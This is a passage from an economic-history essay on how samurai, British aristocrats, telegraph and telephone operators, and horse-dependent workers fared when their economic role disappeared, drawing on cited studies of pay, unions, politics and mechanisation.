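In January 1868 samurai from Satsuma and Chōshū, two domains in the south-west, seized power in the emperor's name. They defeated the shogun's forces in a civil war, and in 1871 they abolished the domains and sent governors to replace the daimyo. The government had gathered troops in case the daimyo resisted, but none did. Yamada points out that more than three quarters of the domains owed more than a year's revenue, so many daimyo were glad to give up their positions. The daimyo kept their private fortunes and received pensions and places in a new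 peerage.

According to Cohen's *Why Did Japan Abolish the Samurai Class During the Meiji Restoration?* (2026), the Conscription Law of 10 January 1873 made men of every class liable to three years' service. The state could now train a farmer's son to fire a rifle and pay him only while he served, which made hereditary warriors much cheaper to replace.

The government had also taken over the domains' stipends, which took up between a quarter and a third of its spending. Many stipends were already much smaller than before the revolution. *National Unification and Land Reform in the Modernization Process of Japan (2)* describes one group of retainers whose largest stipends had been cut by as much as 97 per cent by 1870, and whose average stipend was then about 15 koku a year. A koku is 180 litres of rice, roughly what an adult ate in a year. Abei's father had received a hereditary stipend of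 65 koku, but Abei's was 16.

In December 1873 the government offered to buy out stipends below 100 koku, half in cash and half in certificates, according to the National Archives of Japan's *Sample of Government Certificate for the Stipend (25Yen)*. The price was six years' stipend. Sakeda and Akita report that 94,656 samurai accepted within three years, during which the government extended the offer to larger stipends. Abei wanted to accept, but the governor of his prefecture, probably worried that families would become destitute, tried to talk applicants out of it. Abei protested that anyone who lived on unearned income took the fruits of someone else's labour. Only 10 to 20 per cent of the samurai in his area were willing to give up their stipends.

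In 1876 the government made the exchange compulsory and paid entirely in bonds. Multiplying the number of years' stipend by the interest rate gives the share of the old income that a family kept as yearly interest:

| Size of stipend | Bonds received | Interest rate | Share of income kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | 5 years' stipend | 5% | 25% |
| About 1,000 yen a year | 7.5 years' stipend | 5% | 37.5% |
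| Smallest | 14 years' stipend | 7% | 98% |

These terms favoured the poorest samurai. Those who had refused the earlier offer could now get more than twice as many years' worth of stipend, though none of it in cash. But the percentages refer to stipends that the government and the domains had already cut. In *The Samurai Bond*, Basco and Tang put the yearly cost of paying the samurai at 34.6 million yen before 1868 and 12.8 million after the conversion, a fall of 63 per cent.

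Even before inflation, few families could live on the interest. The voluntary and compulsory exchanges together paid out about 210 million yen, nearly half of Japan's national income in 1876. An equal split among some 400,000 samurai households would have given each 525 yen. At 7 per cent, that would have earned about 37 yen a year, enough to buy six koku of rice at the Tokyo price of the early 1870s, with nothing left for rent or clothes. Most families got less than that because former daimyo received far more.

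Basco and Tang describe high inflation just after the conversion. The bonds paid a fixed sum in yen, so if the price of rice doubled, a family's interest would buy half as much rice. Falling prices in the 1880s made the interest worth more again, but many families had lost their bonds in speculation.

The conversion of their stipends was a state buy-out that the samurai had no right to refuse, whereas unions could refuse the buy-outs they later negotiated. The samurai still did better than Britain's handloom weavers, because a stipend was a recognised claim on the treasury with a known yearly value, and the weavers' skill gave them no such claim.

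### The revolts of 1876 and 1877

The government banned most samurai from wearing swords in 1876, and four major revolts followed within a year. In the largest, the Satsuma Rebellion of 1877, more than 30,000 former samurai fought under Saigō Takamori, a leader of the 1868 revolution who had left the government. The new conscript army defeated them in about eight months, with help from police units that included many former samurai.

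Most samurai did not join the Satsuma revolt. Even if every rebel had come from a different household, only about 8 per cent of samurai families would have been involved. Yamada argues that the government had already recruited the men most capable of leading an opposition, and that samurai from different domains had little experience of acting together. The first point is harder to establish, because nobody knows how many of the new officials would have rebelled without a government job, and government bonds also gave samurai a reason to want the government to survive.

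The government treated landowners more generously. In 1877 it cut the land tax from 3 to 2.5 per cent of land value, partly to stop landlords from supporting the rebels. Landlords supplied much of its revenue, while the samurai had been one of its largest expenses.

### Officials, bankers and the poor

The sociologist Saburō Yasuda, cited by Yamada, estimated that about 30 per cent of former samurai found work in the new state. At first they held nearly 80 per cent of public-sector jobs. Others became teachers or opened private schools.

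Fewer samurai benefited from business. The government lent money to samurai enterprises until 1890, but a survey of 342 state-supported projects found that only 46 per cent had good financial results. Former upper-ranking samurai generally did better because they had more capital and management experience. In 1879 samurai and former daimyo supplied 76 per cent of the capital of Japan's national banks. But only 27 per cent of the samurai bonds, by value, went into those banks, so the 76 per cent figure is weak evidence of how ordinary samurai families fared.

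Yamada cites an estimate that more than half of samurai households eventually had an income from the state or from business. But an inspector who visited Ishikawa prefecture in 1882 found samurai facing hunger and cold, although some had received loans to start businesses. He blamed laziness, but Yamada notes that farmers already owned most of the good land and that the government's deflation policy brought on a recession.

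### How long the advantage lasted

*Mobility and Continuity of Political Elites over Phases of Regime Change* (Matsumoto and Okazaki, 2017) traces the fathers of 2,980 people who held court titles or state honours in 1915. Among those born before 1868, more than 60 per cent were sons of ordinary samurai. Among those born later, that share was substantially lower, while the shares of commoners' sons and of the sons of daimyo and court nobles were higher. Matsumoto and Okazaki conclude that the revolution opened the elite to talent for a time and the government then brought the old upper ranks back in.

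The return of the great families may partly reflect how the study defines the elite. It counts people with inherited titles, including two four-year-old boys who had succeeded their fathers as peers. People born after 1868 were at most 47 in 1915, so many able commoners had yet to earn the honours that would put them in the data. The decline in the samurai share is more convincing, and it also appears in the officer corps. In 1874, 61 of 68 new naval cadets came from warrior families, compared with 25 of 100 by 1914.

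Samurai families still had a large advantage. Ichimura, Sawada and colleagues (2025), in *The Last or Lasting Samurai?*, used directories of prominent people to follow men born between 1876 and 1878, when samurai made up about 5 per cent of the population:

| Field | Samurai families' share of the elite | Chance of reaching it, compared with commoners |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranking public servants | 31.9% | 10 times |
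| Scholars, lawyers, judges and physicians | 26.9% | 8 times |
| High-income business managers | 11.7% | 3 times |

These men were boys or not yet born when the stipends ended, so most of them could not have inherited an official post. Men born to samurai families were heavily overrepresented in these elites, but only about 8 in every 1,000 reached any of them.

*Elite Formation and Family Structure in Prewar Japan* (2025) estimates that the sons of elite fathers were about 30 times as likely as other men to join the elite. This gap is much larger than the one between samurai and commoners.

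### What carried power across

In the first generation, political power depended most on who had controlled the revolution. Men from Satsuma and Chōshū dominated the new government and chose its officials partly through personal connections. This protected them as individuals, but they did not protect the samurai as a class, because they needed the money that went to stipends and had spent their own careers under superiors who owed their rank to birth. Samurai from the losing side could still succeed if they had useful experience. Officials who had served the shogun returned to Tokyo as junior policymakers. Abei, whom the victors had imprisoned in 1868, entered Japan's first parliament in 1890 and later became vice-president of its lower house.

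Education was more important for the next generation. In 1886 samurai were about ten times as likely as commoners to attend secondary school. To test whether schooling itself produced elites, Ichimura and colleagues studied 37 prefectures that opened a second public secondary school between 1892 and 1901. They compared boys who turned 13 just before the opening with those who turned 13 just after. The new schools raised the number of high-ranking public servants from samurai families by 79 per cent, though from a very small base. Among commoners, they raised the number of business managers by 24 per cent and professionals by 23 per cent. Nearly all the additional elite members had fathers who were not in the elite.

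Schooling therefore helped samurai families that had no powerful father to rely on. Their sons went into government while commoners from the same schools went into business, a difference that schooling does not fully explain. Samurai students were more likely to continue to higher education, and they had no family firm to inherit. The revolution removed the legal barriers between classes, but a boy in a prefecture with too few school places still had little chance of high office. This qualifies the claim by Tokyo University of Science (2023), in its announcement of the published version of Matsumoto and Okazaki's study, that changes in political rule are the main cause of social mobility.

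The state still needed administrators after it stopped needing hereditary warriors, and samurai who could do that work kept far more power than those who could not. Compensation in bonds probably did less than administrative skill to preserve power. It turned the former daimyo into bankers and gave other families time to adjust, but the typical bond was too small to buy influence. The daimyo were the exception, since they kept their wealth and rank after the government took away their work in 1871, and many sat in the House of Peers from 1890.

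### The British aristocracy

In a 2025 list of research ideas, Raymond Douglas, one of Kulveit's co-authors on *Gradual Disempowerment*, suggests studying the Meiji Restoration and the fall of the British aristocracy as historical parallels. British aristocrats lost their original military function much earlier than the samurai but kept political power much longer. In 1660 Parliament abolished knight service, under which landholders had owed the king military service or a payment instead. Landowners nevertheless dominated both houses of Parliament for two more centuries. Their families still supplied many army officers, who could buy their commissions until 1871, but the state no longer relied on aristocrats to bring their own armed followers.

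Land ownership explains why British lords kept their power longer than the samurai did. A samurai lived on a salary that the government could stop, whereas a British lord collected rent from tenants, who often voted as he wished. The lord also had a hereditary seat in the House of Lords, which could reject any attempt to take his privileges away. Yamada adds that European monarchs depended on landed nobles for money and support, while Japan's emperor had few ties to the daimyo and did not need them. British landowners also gained strength by allying with leading bankers and merchants.

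Their power declined when these supports weakened. From the 1870s cheap grain from overseas drove down farm prices and rents. The secret ballot of 1872 made it harder for landlords to control their tenants' votes, and the reform of 1884 gave the vote to most male farm labourers. Elected councils took over county government from 1889, and Parliament raised taxes on inherited estates from 1894. When the Lords rejected the 1909 budget, which included new land taxes, the Liberal government fought two elections over the issue. The Parliament Act of 1911 then ended the Lords' power to block money bills and let them only delay most others. Most hereditary peers kept their seats in the Lords until Parliament removed them in 1999.

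## Telegraph and telephone operators, 1870 to 1970

Samurai officials and British landowners had posts or property to rely on when the state stopped needing them as warriors. Telegraph operators in North America had little besides their skill and their unions. Commercial and railroad operators both used Morse code. Commercial operators sent telegrams for the public, in the United States mostly for Western Union, while railroad operators relayed the orders that kept trains from colliding. Commercial operators lost their biggest strikes, but railroad operators built a union that was still defending their jobs in the 1960s. Telephone operators were a larger group, mostly young women, and the dial telephone took over their main task from about 1920 with very little political conflict.

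### Morse as a skill

A telegraph operator sent Morse code by tapping a key, and an operator at the other end of the wire listened to the clicks and wrote or typed the message. Tillotson (1991), in *We may all soon be 'first-class men'*, questioned six former Canadian operators and read the trade's journals. A keen beginner could learn the basics in a year or less, but an average one needed about seven years to handle any wire in a big-city office. By then an operator could judge how fast a stranger was able to receive and notice when a word was garbled. Operators called a person's style of sending a "fist" and admired a musical one.

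The best American operators could keep up 30 to 40 words a minute for hours, and earned two or three times as much as ordinary ones. These figures come from *19th Century Telegraphers (Book Review)* (Haynes, 1992), a review of Edwin Gabler's history *The American Telegrapher*. Ordinary operators earned about as much as skilled manual workers. In Toronto in 1907, monthly pay ranged from 15 to 80 dollars, and women could expect at most about 40.

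Operators nevertheless saw themselves as middle class. Many were the children of farmers or manual workers, and the job let them escape hard physical labour. They wore suits and tried to live in middle-class housing, which was hard to afford on a manual worker's wage. During a strike in 1883, union leaders urged them to behave with dignity and sobriety. Some of the linemen, who maintained the wires, were ready to cut them.

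Long experience did not always help operators get work. S. J. Konenkamp, president of the Commercial Telegraphers' Union, told a federal commission in the 1910s that companies put many men over about 30 on a waiting list and called in an operator paid 50 dollars before one paid 80. In the wage formula, the cost of replacing a veteran was the pay of a junior who could do the work well enough.

### Three lost strikes

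The first big strike against Western Union, in January 1870, failed after about a week. In July 1883 about three quarters of the company's operators walked out. The public largely took their side, because it disliked the company's near-monopoly and Jay Gould, the financier who controlled it. One smaller telegraph company settled quickly, but the strikers ran short of money, and their union called off the strike after four weeks. Western Union made a few concessions, blacklisted the operators it considered militant and made the others sign a loyalty pledge. The Commercial Telegraphers' Union struck in 1907 and also lost badly.

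Morse operators were easy to replace in 1870 and 1883, even though no machine could yet do their work. Too many people had entered the trade, as had happened with handloom weaving before power looms spread. Private schools, which operators called "plug factories", turned out poorly trained graduates. From 1869 Western Union also helped run a free eight-month course for women in New York. Trade magazines urged operators to teach Morse only to close relatives, but this did little to limit the supply of new operators. As Western Union bought its competitors, blacklisted operators also had fewer other employers to turn to.

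British telegraphists had more political influence. After the Post Office took over the telegraphs, they worked for the state, and Parliament had given government employees the vote in 1868. *The Process of Occupational Sex-Typing* describes a "postal bloc" of telegraphists, sorters and postmen who lived in every constituency and rewarded MPs for supporting higher pay. Many MPs made sympathetic speeches and then passed the postal budget unchanged. The postal unions won some concessions through Parliament, but they lost every strike.

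The First World War gave American commercial operators another chance. Western Union had dismissed employees for joining the union, and in 1918 the union took the dispute to the National War Labor Board, which the government had set up to prevent wartime strikes. The board proposed that Western Union let its employees join the union without having to recognise it. The company refused, even after President Wilson appealed to it. The government then took control of the telegraph and telephone companies and put them under the Post Office, whose head, Albert Burleson, was no friendlier to the union. A strike in June 1919 failed. *Whither Industrial Democracy?* (2014) argues that federal intervention helped unions grow during the war, but also led directly to the anti-union policies of many employers in the 1920s.

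The government needed telegraph service more than ever in 1918, so the operators got a hearing, but their union was not recognised. Canadian operators did better. In 1917 they won a strike against the Great North Western telegraph company while the Canadian government was taking over the company's owner. Tillotson notes that the union had little success raising wages there before the state stepped in. By 1920 operators in central Canada earned between 75 and about 155 dollars a month, although prices had also risen steeply.

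### Typists and telephones

The Canadian strike was partly about the printing telegraph, later known as the teleprinter. A typist entered the message on a keyboard and a machine at the other end printed it. By 1917 these printers carried between a third and two thirds of Great North Western's traffic in six cities. The companies hired mostly young women to run the machines, paid these women much less than Morse operators and did not require them to know Morse.

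Great North Western wanted to pay Morse operators according to how busy their wires were, which would have hurt them because printing machines were taking over the busiest wires. The union insisted that pay depend on an operator's skill, whether or not the day's work required it, and won. It also made the company include the printer operators in the contract so that they would not undercut the Morse operators too much, but it did not seriously contest their low pay. The skilled men thus kept their premium for a while by accepting a lower rate for the women who operated the printers.

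This arrangement could not last once printers became much more productive. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (1932) calculated that printer operators in the main news services were more than fifteen times as productive as Morse operators in 1931. Printers were faster, and they also removed the need for an operator at every newspaper that received a dispatch. Replacing one Morse sender and six receivers with a single typist working twice as fast would raise output per operator fourteenfold. The gain was smaller for ordinary telegrams. When Morse disappeared from the British telegraph service in 1934, the Otago Daily Times' *The Morse Code* (1934) reported that a teleprinter operator sent 100 messages an hour, against an average of 36 by Morse.

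Brokerage operators, the best paid, also lost work. Another report by the Bureau of Labor Statistics (1932) found that new systems for sending market prices had displaced more Morse operators than ticker operators.

Meanwhile, customers were moving to the telephone. In the 1930s and early 1940s, a twenty-word telegram from New York to San Francisco and a reply of the same length cost just over 4 dollars, while a three-minute telephone call cost slightly less (Hochfelder 2002, *Constructing an Industrial Divide*). Commercial operators faced both competition from lower-paid typists in their own industry and falling demand for telegrams.

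### The railroad telegraphers

Railroad operators founded their own union in 1886, which became the Order of Railroad Telegraphers. Schwantes's *Regulating the Telegraph* describes it as a militant organisation whose growing power raised the railways' labour costs. Its members were probably harder to replace than commercial operators, because a mistake in a train order could kill people and an operator at a small station also sold tickets, handled freight and tended signals.

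In 1907 Congress passed the Hours of Service Act to reduce accidents caused by exhausted staff. Most train workers could still work 16 hours in a row, but staff who handled train orders could work only 9 hours in 24 at offices open day and night, and 13 at offices open only by day. Some had been working shifts of 12 or 16 hours, so the Act was a success for labour. It was expensive for the railways, because an office that had covered the day with two 12-hour shifts now needed a third operator. Schwantes goes further, writing that the Act in effect required railways to double their skilled operators, which was nearly impossible.

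Railway officials had hesitated to give up the telegraph, but they now moved much of their train dispatching to the telephone and were soon praising it. The nine-hour limit still applied. In *Chicago & Alton Railroad Company v. United States* (1918), the Supreme Court ruled that it covered a switch tender who took and passed on orders by telephone. But the telephone let railways staff the extra shifts with people who had never learned Morse. The law improved operators' working conditions, but it also gave railways a strong reason to stop using operators' skill in Morse.

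The union survived because it had organised operators around the work they did, not only their skill in Morse code. Its contracts commonly reserved the handling of train orders for its members at stations where they worked, whether the orders came by telegraph or telephone. Federal policy also helped. When the government ran the railways during the First World War, it protected union members and signed national agreements with their unions. Burleson did neither for commercial operators. The Railway Labor Act of 1926 then gave railway workers a legal right to organise and bargain.

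By the late 1950s Morse had almost disappeared from the railways, but union members still staffed thousands of small stations. The Chicago and North Western Railway wanted to close or combine stations where the agent had little to do. In December 1957 the union demanded a contract rule barring the railway from abolishing any existing job without the union's consent. The railway asked the courts to forbid a strike over the demand, arguing that it had no duty to bargain over keeping unnecessary jobs. In April 1960 the Supreme Court ruled for the union by five votes to four. The majority held that the demand concerned terms of employment, so a 1932 law prevented federal courts from stopping the strike.

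The ruling gave the telegraphers the right to strike for a veto over job cuts. They struck against the railway for a month in 1962, and the dispute went to arbitration. The award left the railway free to abolish jobs if it gave notice and compensated the people who lost them.

A national agreement in February 1965 gave the union's members more security. Railways promised to keep most workers who had at least two years' service in October 1964 until they retired, died or left, with exceptions if traffic fell sharply. In return, the railways could move and combine jobs more easily. They did not have to replace the protected workers who left. The union merged into the railway clerks' union in 1969.

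Organisation and federal law let railroad telegraphers keep some bargaining power long after the telephone had made Morse code less valuable. Commercial telegraphers had the same skill, which lost its value later in their industry, but they had no comparable protection when the teleprinter spread.

### From switchboard to dial

In the early telephone network, a caller told an operator which number to connect, and the operator plugged a wire into a board. A dial let the caller control switches at the exchange directly. AT&T, which owned most of the US network, expected automatic switching to cut the number of operators in large cities by up to 80 per cent. Operators were still needed for long-distance calls and enquiries. Dial served 32 per cent of AT&T's telephones by 1930 and 60 per cent by 1940, but the last exchanges did not convert to dial until 1978.

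Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, used the fact that cities changed over at different times. They searched company archives and more than 26,000 newspaper pages for the date of each city's "cutover", the moment when engineers disconnected the switchboards and connected the machines. Their main sample contains 2,845 cities of up to 100,000 people, of which 261 had a cutover by 1940. The basic calculation is:

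effect of dial = change in cities with a cutover − change in other cities over the same years

Subtracting the second change removes trends that affected the whole country, such as longer schooling. The method is reliable only if the two sets of cities would otherwise have developed the same way. Larger cities changed over earlier, so Feigenbaum and Gross allowed cities of different sizes to follow different trends. Much of the remaining variation in timing looks accidental. Lawrence, Massachusetts, changed over in 1924, and Lowell, a similar mill town ten miles away, changed over in 1939.

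After a cutover, the number of women aged 16 to 25 who worked as operators immediately fell by 50 to 80 per cent. The original study adjusted for each city's population and number of working young women in every census year. *When Covariates Mask Pre-Trends* (2026) uses the 1910 values of both instead, which reduces the average fall in young operators from about 46 to about 36 per cent, still a large effect.

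### Women who were already operators

Census records make it hard to follow women over time, because most changed their surname when they married. Feigenbaum and Gross worked around this with family trees from a genealogy website, where descendants had matched women's records from before and after marriage. They could trace about one operator in six to the next census, and weighted the sample to represent the rest. They compared operators in cities with and without cutovers, and compared both groups with working women of similar age and background who lived nearby.

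Ten years after a cutover, operators from the affected cities were 8 percentage points less likely to be telephone operators than those from other cities. Among women over 25, the gap was 12 to 14 points, and they were about 7 points less likely to have any paid work. Those who had jobs were in occupations that paid about 5 per cent less, and older operators were more likely to have moved away.

A census taken every ten years misses shorter spells of unemployment. A government survey of 78 displaced operators in two cities found that, a year later, 18 were working for the telephone company again and 33 had found work elsewhere. About a third had done neither, and many of those with jobs had been unemployed for a time or were earning less than before.

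### Women who came of age later

Younger women seem to have adjusted much better. In cities with a cutover, the share of working young women who worked as operators fell by 1.5 percentage points, while the share who worked as typists or secretaries rose by 0.5 points and the share who worked as waitresses rose by 0.8 points. Much of the secretarial growth was in industries that had not employed secretaries before. The new mix of occupations paid about 1 per cent less on average, and about 2 per cent less for women aged 16 to 20.

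Feigenbaum and Gross conclude that dial did not reduce the employment of later cohorts, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that operating jobs disappeared. Cutovers removed operating jobs held by 0.66 per cent of all young white women born in the United States. Their overall employment rate rose by 0.03 percentage points, but the margin of error was about 0.84 points, so the figures do not firmly rule out a fall in employment as large as the loss of operating jobs. Growth in other occupations and the lack of any clear rise in marriage or school attendance make such a fall less likely. Adjustment was harder during the Great Depression and in cities that relied on manufacturing.

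### Why there was so little conflict

Telephone operators struck in Toronto in 1907 and in New England in 1919 over pay, hours and bargaining rights, not over the introduction of dial telephones. In Toronto, more than 400 walked out when Bell Telephone lengthened their day from five hours to eight and cut their hourly pay from about 21 to 16 cents. *The 1907 Bell Telephone Strike* (Sangster 1978) describes newspapers unanimously supporting the women and crowds throwing snowballs at strikebreakers. The operators went back to work when the government promised an inquiry, but won neither their wage demands nor a union. In April 1919, the New England operators shut down most of the region's telephone service for six days and won a raise.

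By the time dial telephones spread, operators had lost most of their independent organisation. A second New England strike failed in 1923, by which time company-controlled unions had replaced independent ones in much of the network. Feigenbaum and Gross think the size of the local network affected where AT&T introduced dial far more than unionisation did. Cities where operators had unionised by 1920 were about 9 percentage points more likely to have a cutover to dial by 1940, which might suggest that AT&T was punishing or avoiding unions, but they find the link weak. In separate work, they explain that automatic switching was at first profitable only in larger markets, and that AT&T had to adapt much of its business before it could use the machines.

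The slow spread of dial also divided the people it affected. A cutover took two or three years to prepare, and up to 40 per cent of operators left in an ordinary year. At that rate, about 22 per cent of the original staff (0.6³) would remain after three years, close to the fifth that AT&T expected to need in a large city. The company could therefore fill many posts with temporary workers and dismiss far fewer permanent ones. But long-serving operators left less often, so cutovers still hurt them badly. They were a minority in any one city, though, and operators in another city might not face a cutover for ten years.

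Much of the loss fell on girls who had not yet been hired. Between 1930 and 1940 the number of young white American-born women operating telephones fell from about 108,000 to 42,000, while the number of other operators rose from about 74,000 to 110,000. A school-leaver who became a typist instead could not strike against a telephone company that had never hired her, and perhaps did not know she had lost anything. Hirschman's account of exit fits this case well, because most young women could easily find other work and few had reason to protest. Telephone companies also asked local businesses to find jobs for displaced operators.

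American women gained the vote nationally in 1920, although operators under 21 were too young to use it, so lack of the vote cannot explain the silence, as it might for the hand spinners. No party had much reason to court operators, who were scattered across thousands of exchanges and expected to leave within a few years. In 1930 the US Senate did vote to remove dial telephones from its own offices, but the senator who proposed this was complaining about having to dial.

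Independent unions grew again after a 1935 law banned company-controlled ones. When about 350,000 telephone workers went on strike in April 1947, long-distance service suffered badly, but people with dial telephones could still make local calls.

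## Working horses and the people who lived by them, 1900 to 1960

Trucks and tractors left almost no work for horses, whereas dial telephone exchanges still needed some operators. Economists have since used the horse to illustrate what machines might do to human workers. But a horse's owner decided whether it would breed, and it could not vote, strike or own anything. The drivers, blacksmiths, farmers and breeders who made their living from horses could do at least some of those things, and some fared much better than others.

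### Why demand for horses rose and then collapsed

England had about 3.25 million working horses in 1901, more than ever before, according to the economic historian Gregory Clark, quoted in Greenspun's *Will smarter computers replace humans?* (2008). By 1924 there were fewer than two million, and by 1960 fewer than 100,000 still worked on British farms. Olmstead and Rhode's *Reshaping the Landscape* (2001) shows that the number of horses and mules on American farms fell from a peak of 26.7 million in 1918 to fewer than 3 million in 1960. The number of American horses kept off farms fell sooner, from about 3.45 million in 1910 to 380,000 in 1925.

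The number of horses in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901, according to *Learning (more) from horse employment history* (2025), a study on the forum LessWrong by an economist who writes as tim h. Railways had seemed likely to make horses redundant, and they did replace them on long journeys. Twenty-nine coaches a day ran between Liverpool and Manchester in early 1830. A railway opened that year, and by 1833 only one coach was left. But trains carried so much traffic that people needed more carts and cabs at each end. Railway companies also kept horses to haul goods where the tracks did not reach, the historian Matthew Lowenstein explains in an interview with the Hoover Institution.

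Trucks could make the short journeys too. Tractors took longer to replace farm horses, because the first ones were enormous and could do little except plough, harrow and drive stationary machines. The Fordson of 1917 was the first mass-produced tractor. The Farmall of 1924 could work between rows of growing crops, and rubber tyres, introduced in the 1930s, made tractors useful for hauling. Gross studied how tractors spread and finds that adoption stayed limited until the machines could do more kinds of work. In 1940 more than half of American farms still had horses or mules and no tractor, but by then few tasks required an animal.

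| Year | Horses and mules on US farms | Tractors' share of farm pulling power |
|---|---|---|
| 1920 | almost 26 million | 11% |
| 1930 | 19.1 million | 40% |
| 1940 | 14.5 million | 65% |
| 1950 | 7.8 million | 88% |
| 1960 | under 3 million | 97% |

The animal counts for 1920 to 1950 come from Csorba (1959), in *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*, and the rest of the table from Olmstead and Rhode. The counts make the change look slower than it was, because a farmer who already had a healthy horse could go on using it for years. Olmstead and Rhode therefore looked at whether breeders were still investing in new horses. They compared the price of a grown horse with the cost of raising one, a ratio they were tempted to call "Dobbin's q" after a measure economists use for company investment:

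Dobbin's q = price of a grown horse ÷ cost of raising a colt

A lasting fall of 10 per cent in the ratio of a horse's price to the cost of raising one reduced the number of colts per horse by about 7 to 9 per cent. Breeders responded quickly, and by the mid-1920s the main breeding states typically had fewer than a third as many licensed stallions as a decade earlier. By then, horses made up only 15 to 30 per cent of new farm power. In 1931 the Department of Agriculture warned that breeders were producing only half the foals needed to maintain the herd.

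Most of the decline therefore came from farmers breeding fewer foals, much as dial telephones reduced operators' jobs mainly because the companies hired fewer girls. Many farmers kept their old animals out of affection. Of the 314,000 horses and mules that disappeared from farms in 1940, only 6 per cent went to federally inspected slaughterhouses, although the share reached nearly half by 1956.

Tractors also made horses cheaper, which slowed the spread of tractors. The real price of a grown horse fell by more than half between 1915 and 1925. The effect was strongest in the South, where farmers could buy animals that northern farmers no longer wanted. Tractor dealers in California took horses in part exchange and shipped them to southern buyers.

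### Drivers, blacksmiths and stable owners

A teamster was originally someone who drove a team of horses. The International Brotherhood of Teamsters formed in 1903 and lost a long, violent strike in Chicago two years later. It began admitting truck drivers early, and by 1910 its full name included "Chauffeurs" as well as "Stablemen". In 1940 it replaced "Stablemen" with "Warehousemen". Membership grew from about 75,000 in 1933 to more than a million by the early 1950s. In 1964 the union signed a single national contract covering about 400,000 truck drivers.

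Trucks replaced horses but still needed drivers. Teamsters had to learn to handle an engine, but their knowledge of streets, loads and customers kept its value. In the wage formula, trucks did little to lower the cost of replacing a driver, although firms needed fewer drivers to move the same goods.

The end of horse haulage gave the union a new industry to organise, but much of its later strength had other sources. Trucks carried freight between cities, which horses had largely stopped doing when the railways came. After a successful strike in Minneapolis in 1934, organisers recruited long-distance drivers across the Midwest. If a company resisted the union in one city, drivers elsewhere could then refuse its freight. Federal law protected union organising from 1935, and another law of that year limited the entry of new trucking companies and regulated freight rates, so existing firms could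 more easily pass higher wages on to customers. The union lost status while its bargaining power was still growing, and the main American labour federation expelled it for corruption in 1957.

Horseshoers had a union too, but their work depended on horses, and the union shrank to a small body whose members worked mainly at racetracks. Blacksmiths did many jobs besides shoeing. The US census counted more than 200,000 of them in 1910 and fewer than 100,000 in 1950. The decline in horses explains only part of that fall, because factories were also taking over the production of tools and metal parts. Some smiths moved into welding or repairing cars and farm machinery.

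Owners of livery stables, which hired out and boarded horses, lost a business but often had a building in the middle of town that could become a garage. Neither group became a lasting force in national politics. They were small proprietors scattered across thousands of towns, and those with useful tools or premises could change trades without help from the state.

### Farmers and the feed that horses no longer ate

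In 1915 American horses and mules ate the crops from 93 million acres, more than a quarter of harvested cropland. About 14 million of those acres fed animals in cities and mines, and farmers lost that market when trucks arrived. The other 79 million acres fed horses and mules on farms. As tractors replaced them, farmers could use that land to grow food for sale and graze cattle on some 80 million acres of pasture that horses had used.

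Each farmer could now sell crops from land that had fed horses, but together farmers produced more than buyers wanted at the old prices. Olmstead and Rhode conclude that the extra land almost surely lowered prices and added to the pressure for government help. They do not estimate by how much, but their acreage figures allow a rough calculation. By 1930 about 28 million acres, or about 8 per cent of harvested cropland, had stopped growing feed. If that land had raised food output by 8 per cent, and prices had to fall by 2 per cent to sell each additional 1 per cent, prices would have dropped by about 16 per cent. Farm prices actually fell by more than half between 1929 and 1932. The horse's decline probably contributed to the farm crisis, but less than the Depression did.

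James Howard, who led the American Farm Bureau Federation in the early 1920s, urged farmers to use more horses and fewer tractors so that the animals would eat the surplus grain. A newspaper editorial, *Farmers Would Make a Mistake*, called this a harmful retreat from the machine age. Farmers also had little reason to follow Howard's plan, because a farmer who kept horses would bear the whole cost, while every grain grower would share any rise in prices.

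The government could make farmers act together, but farm groups disagreed about how, as Saloutos and Hicks (1951) describe in *Agricultural Discontent in the Middle West, 1900-1939*. Congress twice passed the McNary-Haugen plan to have a public agency sell surplus crops abroad and keep prices up at home, but President Coolidge vetoed it in 1927 and 1928. In 1933, with some farmers on strike, Congress began paying farmers to plant less. Price supports followed and continued beyond 1960.

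Votes and land help to explain why farmers won this protection. About 30 per cent of Americans lived on farms in 1920. Thinly populated states had as many senators as crowded ones, and Congress did not redistribute seats in the House of Representatives after the 1920 census, although doing so would have given the cities more seats. The programmes survived even in 1960, when fewer than 9 per cent of Americans lived on farms. Farmers, like India's handloom weavers after independence, could use elections to get help. Many farmers also owned valuable property, which most weavers did not, and subsidies raised its value.

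People who worked on farms without owning them did much worse. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that by 1960 the tractor had replaced the work of about 1.7 million people, accounting for 27 per cent of the fall in farm employment since 1910. By 1944 tractors were saving 1.7 billion hours of labour a year compared with 1917–21, including 760 million hours previously spent caring for horses and mules.

Farm labourers gained little from the laws of the 1930s. The federal laws that protected union organising and set a minimum wage excluded them. In the South, landlords who took payments to grow less cotton often evicted tenants, and most Black southerners could not vote. The mechanical cotton picker later removed much of the remaining work. Heinicke and Grove, in *Machinery Has Completely Taken Over*, report that the region's rural workforce had largely left by 1970.

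### The breeders' campaign

Horse breeders and their allies fought the tractor. The Horse Association of America blamed tractors for many of the farm bankruptcies of the early 1920s, arguing that farmers who had once grown their own power and fuel now had to buy both. Olmstead and Rhode reply that tractors accounted for only about 6 per cent of farmers' spending in 1955. That figure shows that tractors were affordable by then, but not whether farmers who had borrowed to buy one before the price crash of 1920 could afford it.

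Horse advocates also complained that banks accepted tractors but not horses as security for loans. The South's leading farm journal insisted that animals that had served people for thousands of years would not disappear on a manufacturer's orders, according to *Book Review Mule South to Tractor South* in Small Farmer's Journal.

The campaign failed to stop the spread of tractors. In 1920 about 73 per cent of American farms had horses, but only 1.5 per cent had a stallion, so customers greatly outnumbered specialised breeders. About half the states regulated stallion services, but a law against tractors would have hurt far more farmers than it helped. Many breeders were already leaving the business while the association campaigned. Those who owned farmland could raise something else and benefit from the same price supports as their neighbours.

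### Are human workers like horses?

The economist Wassily Leontief used the fate of the horse to warn about computers. In *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (1979), he pointed out that rising productivity can hide a worker's decline. As tractors replaced horses, the harvest per remaining horse rose, even though horses were becoming less worthwhile to keep. In a 1982 essay, quoted by Conversable Economist (2016), he doubted that human labour would remain the main factor of production.

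He took the comparison further in a chapter of the National Research Council's *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983), reprinted on the website Fabius Maximus (2015). He argued that lower wages could delay automation, just as smaller rations of oats could delay the replacement of horses. But tractors could keep improving, while a horse's rations could be cut only so far. Olmstead and Rhode's evidence supports this point, since cheaper horses and feed slowed the adoption of tractors but did not stop it.

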